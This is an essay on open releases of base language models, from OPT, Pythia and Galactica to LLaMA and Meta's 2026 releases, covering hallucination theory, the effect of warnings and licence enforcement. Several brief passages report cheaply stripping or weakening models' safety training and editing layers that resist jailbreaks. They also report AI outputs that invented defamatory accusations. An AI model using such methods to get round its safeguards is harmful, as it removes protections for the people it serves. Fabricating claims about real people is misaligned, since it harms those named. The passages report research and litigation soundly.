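A training logbook is more useful to people building models than to people using them. Leahy's weak copy of GPT-2 had shown how much can depend on training details missing from a paper, and Meta was now publishing such details for a model more than 100 times larger. This made the research easier to check and reproduce, but it also helped anyone training a competitor, including groups with no interest in safety. By EleutherAI's reasoning, this hardly matters, because groups with enough money would have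 succeeded anyway. Meta was evidently more worried about the weights, since it made the logbook public but required an application for access to OPT-175B.

### Pythia and the study of training

GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT were single attempts at a large model, so researchers could not easily separate the effects of size, data and training time. EleutherAI designed its next release, Pythia (2023), to make this easier. It consists of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with one version of each size trained on the Pile and another on a copy with duplicates removed. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for every model, the first taken before training began. It also kept the training text in the same order for each model, so researchers could work out exactly what text a given checkpoint had been trained on.

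One study in the Pythia paper depended on these checkpoints and could not have been done with the final weights alone. In 2022 other researchers had shown that GPT-J was better at arithmetic problems that appeared more often in the Pile, which suggests that it partly remembered answers instead of calculating them. Black and colleagues expected the same of GPT-3 and the FairSeq models but could not check, because the developers had not released the training data. Pythia's developers tested when in training this dependence on frequency begins. In the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, it appeared after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and it was largely absent from earlier checkpoints and smaller models.

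Pythia's models were small even for 2023, so findings from them may not hold for the largest systems. But they could be useful for research without being powerful, which makes the risks and benefits of releasing them much easier to weigh than in Leahy's argument. EleutherAI could give researchers something no company offered, without giving malicious users a better model than they already had.

### Which research needs a base model

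*The Use of Open Models in Research*, a 2025 CSET study by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, provides a partial test of Leahy's claim that researchers need weights. They reviewed the most cited papers that named one of eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. Of the 137 closed-model papers they examined for comparison, almost all relied on prompting alone.

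CSET did not separate base models from tuned ones, so the last column of the table is an inference from what each use involves. The other columns give CSET's findings. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways.

| Research use | Share of the 258 papers | Needs weights | Needs a base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | mostly | to study post-training from its starting point |
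| Examining a model's internals | 27% | mostly | if the question is about pretraining |
| Compression | 27% | yes | no |
| Other modifications | 16% | yes | rarely |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | yes | usually |
| Combining models | 8% | yes | no |
| Testing hardware | 1% | yes | no |
| Prompting | not counted | no | to see behaviour before post-training |

Continued pretraining means training a model further on a large body of plain text, as one group did with Llama 2 and medical articles. A base model suits this best because the new training resembles the old, whereas a tuned model may lose some of its chat behaviour. Research on refusals needs a tuned model that has safeguards to study. In one paper that CSET describes, researchers in Singapore located and edited the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that help them resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. Measuring what post-training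 changes requires both versions, and Lin and colleagues used both when they compared the choices of base and tuned Llama 2 token by token.

Some safety research doesn't require access to model weights. CSET cites a team that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a handful of examples. But such services are limited, and companies can change them at any time. During CSET's study, OpenAI cut the amount of data a customer could upload from 1 GB to 512 MB. Customers could also never see how fine-tuning had changed the model's internals.

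These findings support the claim that weights make more kinds of research possible, but also the objection that publication speeds up capability gains, because much of the work Miller and colleagues describe made models perform better or run more cheaply. Universities contributed to 87% of the papers, which fits Leahy's picture of researchers who cannot afford to train their own models, although academics also publish more than companies do. The sample is also biased against releases like EleutherAI's. CSET chose model families for their popularity and performance, and acknowledged that this excluded models that researchers pick for their open data or intermediate checkpoints. The count therefore leaves out much of the research that depends most on seeing how a base model was made.

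## Galactica in 2022 and warnings about hallucination

Six months after OPT, Meta published another family of base models, Galactica, trained mostly on scientific papers. On 15 November 2022 it opened a website where anyone could type a request and read the model's answer. It closed the site on 17 November, after scientists and journalists complained that the answers were often false. Meta had warned that the model could hallucinate, meaning that it could produce fluent text that is wrong or invented. The warnings were accurate, but Meta also described the model's abilities in a way that encouraged people to rely on it.

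### A base model for science

In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe five models with 125 million to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models on 106 billion tokens of text, compared with at least 300 billion for GPT-3. About 83% of the tokens came from 48 million papers. Most of the rest came from code, reference works and scientific databases, and only 1% from general web pages. The researchers thought that uncurated web text taught models misinformation and stereotypes, and hoped that a smaller, selected collection would suit science better. To get more out of it, they trained the models on the whole collection about four times.

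Another 0.3% of the collection, about 358 million tokens, consisted of prompts, which were tasks written out as text with their answers. Most concerned chemical properties, and the others included multiple-choice questions, summaries and dialogues. GPT-NeoX-20B's training text happened to include question-and-answer pages, but Meta deliberately added prompts so that a fairly small model could answer questions without post-training. Galactica is therefore a poor choice for seeing what plain text prediction produces. Taylor and colleagues disclosed the mixture and marked the test results it could have improved.

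Taylor and colleagues also put special markers around every citation in the training text, so that a researcher could give the model a passage and have it predict the reference. They tried identifying each cited paper by its title or by a code. Titles gave more accurate predictions, but smaller models were more likely to invent titles. They chose titles anyway, and used Galactica to suggest missing citations for their own paper.

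To measure how many scientific facts the models could reproduce, they compared Galactica with OPT, BLOOM and a version of GPT-3.

| Test | Galactica, 120 billion parameters | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known equations | 68.2% | 49.0% |
| Products of chemical reactions | 43.1% | 35.1% |
| Classification of minerals | 29.4% | 18.3% |
| Constellations of galaxy clusters | 24.2% | 21.7% |
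| Properties of amino acids | 21.0% | 14.0% |
| Biomedical facts | 8.0% | 9.7% |

Galactica won five of the six tests, with fewer parameters than OPT or BLOOM. But for a scientist deciding whether to trust an answer, the scores in the middle column matter more than the comparison. The largest Galactica model got almost a third of the equations wrong and failed most of the time on every other test. Taylor and colleagues suspected that badly suited prompts explained the biomedical result. They also acknowledged that a model may blend facts when it stores them in its weights, and that it would probably need an outside source for fine details.

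### Promise and caution in one release

Meta promoted Galactica as able to summarise academic literature, solve maths problems, write encyclopedia articles and annotate molecules, according to VentureBeat (2023). Taylor and colleagues predicted that a single model of this kind would be the next way people access scientific knowledge.

Meta was more careful in the model card, which Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* reproduces. It named researchers as the main intended users, cautioned against production use without safeguards and gave no guarantee of truthful output. It also warned that training on good academic text does not prevent hallucination, "especially for less popular and less cited scientific concepts". This warning is more useful than OpenAI's general statement that GPT-2 does not distinguish fact from fiction, because readers can learn from it where to expect errors. But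 Meta also suggested in the card that Galactica could become a new way to discover academic literature, the use in which invented references do the most damage.

The website had warnings too, including a notice beside each output. Users ignored them, tested them or made fun of them. MIT Technology Review reported that users got Galactica to write an encyclopedia-style article about the history of bears in space. Galactica also produced fake papers, some under the names of real scientists. Al-Sibai's *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers* described the results as plausible at first sight but nonsensical.

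Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew and found its answers wrong or biased, though they sounded authoritative. He feared that such text would end up in real scientific submissions. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, mocked Meta for offering access to humanity's knowledge while warning that the model made things up. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the same university, told MIT Technology Review that Meta had presented Galactica as a source of facts when the demo behaved like a game of autocomplete. The magazine accused large technology companies of having a blind spot about the limits of language models, in a passage reposted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*.

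After the demo closed, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the users, complaining on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it". That fairly describes the request about bears, since the person asking wanted something absurd, but it doesn't apply to Black, who had asked the kind of question that Meta invited scientists to ask.

Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, gave a more considered defence a year later, telling VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project with a low-key release and that the public had come to expect a product. It is hard to call the release low-key, since it came with a public website and a list of things the model could do for scientists. Pineau also claimed that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. That may be true, given the results above, but a lower error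 rate does not help a reader identify the remaining errors. She conceded that Meta had probably misjudged expectations and should have published a guide to responsible use. LeCun later cited the reaction to Galactica as the reason researchers had to apply for access to Meta's next model, LLaMA.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, supported the scientific work but thought Meta should have assessed the benefits and harms more thoroughly before opening the demo. He also saw a risk of large-scale fakery and noted that the field had no agreed way to weigh it against exciting uses. His view seems the soundest, because publishing the weights for researchers and offering the public a website that wrote encyclopedia articles were separate decisions, and most of the trouble came from the website.

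Meta withdrew only the demo website. The Conversation noted at the time that anyone could still use the code, and Hugging Face counted 701 downloads of the largest model in one recent month. The most prominent warning was the notice the website showed beside each output, so people who run a downloaded copy don't see it.

Two weeks after Meta took down the Galactica demo, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts. OpenAI acknowledged this in its announcement and called the problem challenging to fix. ChatGPT still reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. The releases differed in that ChatGPT was a tuned model offered as a general assistant, but both came with similar warnings. Those warnings did not keep the Galactica demo online or prevent ChatGPT from growing quickly.

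### Why accurate training data does not prevent hallucination

Meta selected Galactica's training text carefully, but the model still invented references. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this should happen even when the training text contains no errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins by comparing the task of generating a true statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Generating is at least as hard, because a model that rarely produces falsehoods must in effect give low probability to all the false statements it could have made. Researchers can therefore use a model's probabilities to classify statements, then use its classification mistakes to predict how often it will generate errors.

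Suppose $V$ is the set of valid statements on some subject and $E$ is the set of plausible but false ones. The classifier gets a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which is all valid, and half are picked at random from $E$. It accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the probability that the model generates an error satisfies

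$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The classifier can err by accepting a falsehood. Every falsehood it accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so if it accepts 10% of the falsehoods, they make up at least 10% of the model's output.

It can also go wrong by rejecting a true statement that the model finds unlikely. Suppose 10% of the training text consists of such statements. A model that matches its training text overall will also produce unlikely statements about 10% of the time. There are far fewer valid statements than possible errors, so valid ones can make up only a little of that 10%, at most $|V|/|E|$, and the rest must be errors. The factor of two appears because each kind of statement makes up only half the test.

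The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining makes $\delta$ small. If the two shares differed, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the loss, so training would continue to adjust them.

For a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction $|V|/|E|$ is about half a percentage point. If $\delta$ is zero, a model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements will generate false ones at least 19% of the time.

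Birthdays are hard for a language model because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples and apply it to new words, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate for such facts from the share that appear exactly once in training. They use Alan Turing's method, in which the share of items seen once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorised the facts it saw once, but their share indicates how many others it has never seen and so may get wrong.

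The 20% is approximate because the theorem subtracts some corrections from it. With $N$ training examples, the largest is $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$. The corrections total about one percentage point for a billion examples, leaving a minimum error rate of 19%, and about 12 points for a million, leaving 8%. An earlier version of the argument, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not allow for prompts or for answers such as "I don't know".

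This fits what Meta reported about Galactica. Much of science consists of details that only one or two papers record, and Galactica did worst on less cited concepts and tended to suggest popular papers when predicting citations. Careful selection of training text can remove a different cause of error, the repetition of falsehoods from that text, which Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out". But it cannot supply missing facts or help when a model is badly suited to a task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although a reasoning model from the same company counted correctly by spelling the word out.

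Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never invent anything. But it would be a poor model of language, with a large $\delta$, and pretraining does not produce such a model. Post-training can, and it does reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions. They blame the remaining invention on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that always guessed would outscore one that said "I don't know" when unsure. They propose telling models the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer lost nine points and a correct one earned one, for example, guessing would be worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in placing part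 of the blame on other people's tests, but the scoring problem is real and easy to check.

This makes the standard disclaimer true of every well-trained base model, so it is uninformative about any particular one. A developer could write a more useful notice by naming the kinds of fact that appear rarely in the training data, as Meta began to do in Galactica's model card. If developers published their training data, outsiders could count how often those facts appear.

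### Do warnings change what readers do?

Researchers have mostly tested warnings on chatbots, so their results apply to base models only indirectly. The largest recent experiment concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first disclosed that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third also warned that this could harm their relationships.

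The plain disclosure made no detectable difference. The two stronger banners slightly lowered participants' trust in the chatbot's moral qualities, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and their rating of its objectivity, by 0.11. They did not reliably make participants less convinced that they had been in the right (differences of 0.08 and 0.09, neither statistically significant) or more willing to repair the relationship.

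The experiment does not rule out a small benefit of warnings for judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and their margins of error for the stronger banners' effect on self-perceived rightness extend to 0.19 and 0.20. Warnings might also work better against hallucination, because a reader can look up a date but not who was right in a quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues leave that question open.

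*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested factual reliance more directly. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a bonus for correct answers. One group saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the advice. Other groups saw uncertain words highlighted or got an explanation that did not state the answer.

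All the interventions tended to reduce reliance on the model, even when its advice was good. Only the disclaimer helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice more accurately, and only on the logic questions. A participant can check a logical argument by thinking harder about it, which is difficult with a photograph of beans. A person who asked Galactica for a reference would have needed to look up the paper to check it, so the value of a warning depended on whether they were willing to do that.

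There is some evidence that a warning helps readers notice hallucinations. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) had participants rate genuine text, text with a minor hallucination and text with a major one. A warning lowered the perceived accuracy of both kinds of hallucinated text but did not affect that of genuine text. It did not significantly change how willing people were to like or share the text. Participants also correctly identified only 29% of the minor hallucinations, the kind most likely to remain in a scientific paper, compared with 53% of the major ones.

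Results for medical advice are similar. *But it sounded confident* varied the accuracy and tone of a chatbot's advice and whether it came with a disclaimer. Accuracy had the strongest effect on trust. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, depending on the scenario, and the paper concludes that they are not a reliable safeguard.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, suggests that warnings may backfire because some readers take them as a sign of honesty. The evidence is thin, since the idea rests on a few comments from a study of 52 participants, most of them highly educated. Todkar found no significant effect from moving a disclaimer or making it bold. The measurement is also doubtful, because participants rated a disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on pages without one, and between 3.23 and 3.40 on pages with one.

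A label on a specific item seems to work better than a general warning. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments, and reduced people's intention to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11. A warning like "This model may make mistakes" applies equally to every sentence, so it gives readers no more reason to check one than another.

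Some warnings have become rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. The share of answers stating that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no such disclaimer.

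The decline is real, but the figures have limitations. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though it may be more useful to a patient than a statement about the model's qualifications. They also tested the models through APIs, so they missed any permanent notice on a chat website. Their second headline figure, a fall to 1.05% for questions about medical images, is hard to reconcile with their finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its image answers.

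Even the earlier disclaimers were rare where patients most needed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. These disclaimers probably come from post-training, so a base model will add one only where its training text makes one likely. Its users depend on warnings in the model card, which people who read only the output will not see.

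### How courts have treated the warnings

The first American judgment on whether a chatbot's hallucination can be defamatory gave weight to disclaimers. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case at the start (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*), but in May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

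*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length. Cason used the warnings twice, first in holding that the output did not state facts about Walters, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed it without checking. Riehl had seen the disclaimers, and MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge as saying that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him. But he also knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and he knew that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) notes that he also already knew about the lawsuit, and that he established within an hour and a half of further research that the claim was false.

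The second use concerned whether OpenAI acted with "actual malice", meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters had to show this because he was a public figure. Cason cited OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and to warn users as evidence that it had not acted with actual malice. She also rejected Walters's argument that releasing ChatGPT was negligent in itself because OpenAI knew it would hallucinate. In her view, that reasoning would make a developer liable for every mistake, no matter how much care it took.

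Walters would have lost without any of this because he admitted that he had suffered no damage, which limits how much the case proves. Goldman, a law professor, said that if disclaimers were enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits like this would be pointless. The order does not go that far, since it concerned one unusually well-informed reader, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. OpenAI would face a much harder case if someone who had never used ChatGPT saw the claim in a copied paragraph and refused to hire Walters.

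The Regional Court of Munich has since taken a stricter view. It issued a temporary injunction against Google, reported in June 2026, because AI-written summaries in Google's search results had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people are not normally excused for a false statement because others could disprove it. According to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026), the court also held that the summary was self-contained and did not mention unreliable content. This leaves open whether a prominent warning beside the false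 claim would have changed the result. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

In July 2026 a Delaware judge also let conservative activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google go ahead. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable at this stage, so the decision does not determine whether Google is liable. Part of Starbuck's evidence is a statement by Google's AI that it had shown those accusations to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that nobody should rely on that figure, since Starbuck himself alleges that the AI routinely makes things up. The judge declined to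 assume that all of the AI's statements were false.

In all these cases the warning went to someone other than the person harmed. A disclaimer may protect that person indirectly by persuading a reader to check a claim, but Walters and Starbuck could not control whether anyone did. A disclaimer can also help the company in court, as it helped OpenAI, even if there is no evidence that it changes most readers' behaviour.

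The cases also all involved a company that ran its own model and could put a warning next to the answer. With open weights, whoever runs the downloaded copy decides what its readers see. The Munich court's reasoning seems to fit that operator better than the original developer, since the operator presents the text as its own. Reasoning like Cason's would be less help to an operator that had removed the warnings, because its readers would not have seen them. Meta's caution against using Galactica in production without safeguards might still help Meta by showing that it had told the operator about the risk.

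## LLaMA in 2023 and the limits of licence terms

Three months after closing the Galactica demo, Meta released another family of base models, this time with restricted access. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), posted on 24 February, Meta offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and said it would decide each application separately. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Anyone could then get the weights, and most people who downloaded them had never agreed to Meta's terms.

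### A base model by application

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens and the smallest on one trillion, because a smaller model trained on more text takes less computing power to run and fine-tune. Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3, a model 13 times its size, on most benchmarks. That made LLaMA more useful than OPT-175B to researchers with modest hardware and to anyone else who obtained it.

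Meta's main warning was in LLaMA's model card, a copy of which is on Hugging Face. Meta wrote that LLaMA was a base model and so "should not be used on downstream applications without further risk evaluation and mitigation". Downstream applications are products built on the model. Meta explained that it had not trained LLaMA with human feedback, so the model could produce toxic text. This is more useful than a general notice about false statements, because developers can see which stage of training is missing. But Meta set no minimum for "further risk evaluation", so a developer who tried only ten prompts could claim to have followed the advice.

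Even Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, described the terms imprecisely. He blamed the application form on the reaction to Galactica and, according to VentureBeat, announced that the research community would get the models under GPL v3, an open-source licence that allows commercial use. That licence covered Meta's code for running LLaMA, but not the weights. A researcher who had read only LeCun's post could have broken the real terms in good faith.

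### The leak and the senators' letter

The 4chan link, posted on Friday 3 March, led to a torrent. Torrent users download files from each other's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that someone had proposed adding it to Meta's GitHub page. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

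Meta did not deny the leak, as Boughedda noted at Investing.com. A spokesperson said the company shared such models with researchers so they could help evaluate and improve them. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. It also sent copyright notices to websites, and GitHub removed a popular tool for downloading the weights.

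A week after the weights leaked, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run LLaMA on a laptop by storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen. At that precision the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, needs about 3.5 GB of memory. Three days later Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, which they had made for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 sample instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. A hobbyist could therefore afford a rough version of the post-training that Meta had left out.

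On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread, given how little it had done to prevent this, and asked how it had assessed the risks before releasing the model. As an example of abuse, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needs money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it.

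The senators had a good point about access. Their example is weaker evidence about LLaMA in particular, because they compared a tuned model with one that nobody had trained to refuse requests. Other base models were already public, and the senators did not show how much LLaMA added to what a scammer could do with those models or without any model.

Meta responded six weeks later by releasing a new model to almost everyone. It kept an application form but stopped judging applicants case by case, and it put its effort into a version with safety training.

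### Llama 2 and its two versions

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It published each size as both a base model and a chat model, and allowed commercial use of both. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes the base models as suited to general language applications and the chat models as fine-tuned for dialogue. Meta also issued a guide to responsible use, which it had not done for Galactica.

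Because Meta released both the base and chat versions of Llama 2, anyone could download them and check what post-training had changed. Meta reported in its Llama 2 paper that about 25% of the 70-billion-parameter base model's outputs were toxic on ToxiGen, a test built from prompts about minority groups, while the chat model produced almost no toxic output. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 50% for the base model to 64% for the chat model. These tests use prompts designed to provoke bad answers, so the percentages do not predict how often an ordinary user would see toxic or false text.

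Releasing the base version also made it easy to get a model without refusals. The added danger was probably small, because Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues later showed they could remove the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter chat model for less than $200. Withholding the base model would have added only that amount to a determined abuser's expenses, and researchers would have lost their point of comparison.

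Meta applied the same licence and list of forbidden uses to both versions. A company could legally give customers access to the raw base model as long as it followed those rules, so the different advice for each version was not binding.

### Three controls and how each one fails

Meta used three kinds of control over these models. An application process is meant to keep weights away from people the developer does not trust and to leave a record of everyone else. It works only while every recipient keeps the weights private. If each of $n$ recipients has an independent probability $p$ of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is

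$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

Suppose each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights. The chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. Meta wanted many researchers to study LLaMA, and it later counted more than 100,000 requests for access. Sharing the weights more widely made the application process less able to protect them. Once a copy is available by torrent, rejecting an applicant stops only those unwilling to download it without permission.

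A user who breaks a licence's use restrictions loses permission to copy and use the model, and may be sued. Someone who downloads a leaked copy hasn't agreed to the licence, so the developer has to rely on copyright. It is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, because American law protects what a human author creates and an automated process sets the values of the weights. Websites usually comply with copyright notices anyway, as GitHub did, because fighting one is rarely worth the trouble, but people sharing a torrent have less to lose by ignoring them.

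In July 2022, BigScience, a research project with more than 1,000 participants, published BLOOM, a base model with 176 billion parameters. Anyone could download the weights, but the model's Responsible AI Licence restricted their use. The licence prohibited 13 uses, including giving medical advice, harassing people, and making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. Another was spreading BLOOM's text without stating that a machine had generated it, a disclosure that OpenAI had only requested for GPT-2. Anyone who passed on the model or a modified version had to impose the same restrictions on the recipient.

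Passing the restrictions on solves part of LLaMA's problem, because a person who gets BLOOM from a third party should still receive the terms. But the terms are hard to enforce. BigScience was a temporary collaboration of volunteers, poorly placed to sue people around the world, and a spammer who ignored every rule would be hard to identify. The restrictions are also so broad that a clinic testing BLOOM on summaries of lab results could break the rule on medical advice without harming anyone. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that forbid particular uses, and this distinction also affects a developer's duties under EU law.

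For Llama 2, Meta moved the forbidden uses into a separate acceptable-use policy and made following it a condition of the licence. The policy banned military use, espionage, and presenting the model's output as human writing. It also required deployers to tell their users about the system's known dangers. Meta could not monitor downloaded copies, so it relied on others to notice and report breaches.

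In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The breach became known only because the researchers had written about their model, ChatBIT, which they described as a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and against its policy. Reuters noted that Meta had few ways to enforce that policy because the model was public.

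It is doubtful that the Chinese military gained much. The researchers used only about 100,000 military dialogues. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, called that a drop in the ocean compared with the data used to train most models, and questioned what it could have achieved. She had an interest in playing the matter down, but the 13-billion-parameter Llama was old and fairly weak by then, and Chinese companies had published good models of their own. Meta's ban on military use did nothing to stop the Chinese researchers, but it restricted the American organisations that had waited for permission. Days after the report, Meta announced an exception that let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

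### Whom the terms do bind

*Runaway LLaMA*, an article in an AI newsletter, predicted soon after the leak that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers obeyed Meta's rules. Its example was Stanford, which held back the trained weights of Alpaca while it discussed their release with Meta.

The same example supports a defence of the terms, because Stanford was not the only group to comply. The team behind Vicuna, another chatbot based on LLaMA, at first published only the difference between its weights and Meta's. Users had to add this difference to LLaMA's weights to recover Vicuna, so they needed a copy of LLaMA. A leaked copy worked as well as an approved one, so this was no barrier to misuse. But the team would not have taken this trouble if it had thought the licence meaningless.

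Companies took the terms even more seriously. In May 2023 the start-up MosaicML released MPT-7B, a base model trained for about $200,000 and advertised as similar in quality to LLaMA and open to commercial use. Other researchers trained OpenLLaMA, a reproduction of LLaMA under a permissive licence. The leaked weights were free, so spending money on a replacement made sense only because businesses did not dare to build products on a model they had no right to use. A company has customers, lawyers and assets that a court can seize, and its competitors would gladly report it.

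Restrictions may also set norms by recording what a developer considers unacceptable, even if it never sues anyone. There is some evidence that restrictions spread, since Stability AI used a licence derived from BLOOM's for its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Meta could also cite its policy immediately when Reuters asked about ChatBIT. But a norm is weak if a developer can waive it for its own government, and several later developers, including DeepSeek, chose licences with no use restrictions. The defence of licence restrictions is strongest for commercial terms, where breaches are visible and the offenders are worth suing. It is weak for terms against fraud or military use, which worried the senators more.

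### Meta's open releases in 2026

Meta kept publishing base models through the Llama 3.1 family in 2024. Llama 3.3, released that December, came only as a tuned model. In *Will you be releasing the base model?* on Hugging Face, the user migtissera asked about this, and Meta's staff replied that the base was still the same as 3.1's. That is a reasonable excuse, since researchers could compare Llama 3.3 with a base they already had. Meta released base versions again with its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

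In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, keeping both the base and tuned weights private. *Life After Llama* describes this as a turn away from open weights, and The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) links it to Meta falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include new open models.

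The first of these was Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta published on 10 August under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that forbids no particular use. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces the model card, in which Meta lists everything it released: the full weights, two compressed versions, a small companion model that speeds up generation, and the component that processes images. Meta did not release a base version. Although Muse Glimmer, unlike LLaMA, has been through safety training, Meta recommends in the card that developers add their own safeguards and do their own safety testing, much as it did for LLaMA.

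A base version of Muse Glimmer might not have been very informative anyway. Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model* reports that Meta trained it mainly by logit distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one, here Muse Spark, assigns to each possible next token. If Muse Spark had already been through post-training, Muse Glimmer would have picked up some of the resulting behaviour before its own post-training began, and an early checkpoint would be a poor guide to what plain text prediction produces.

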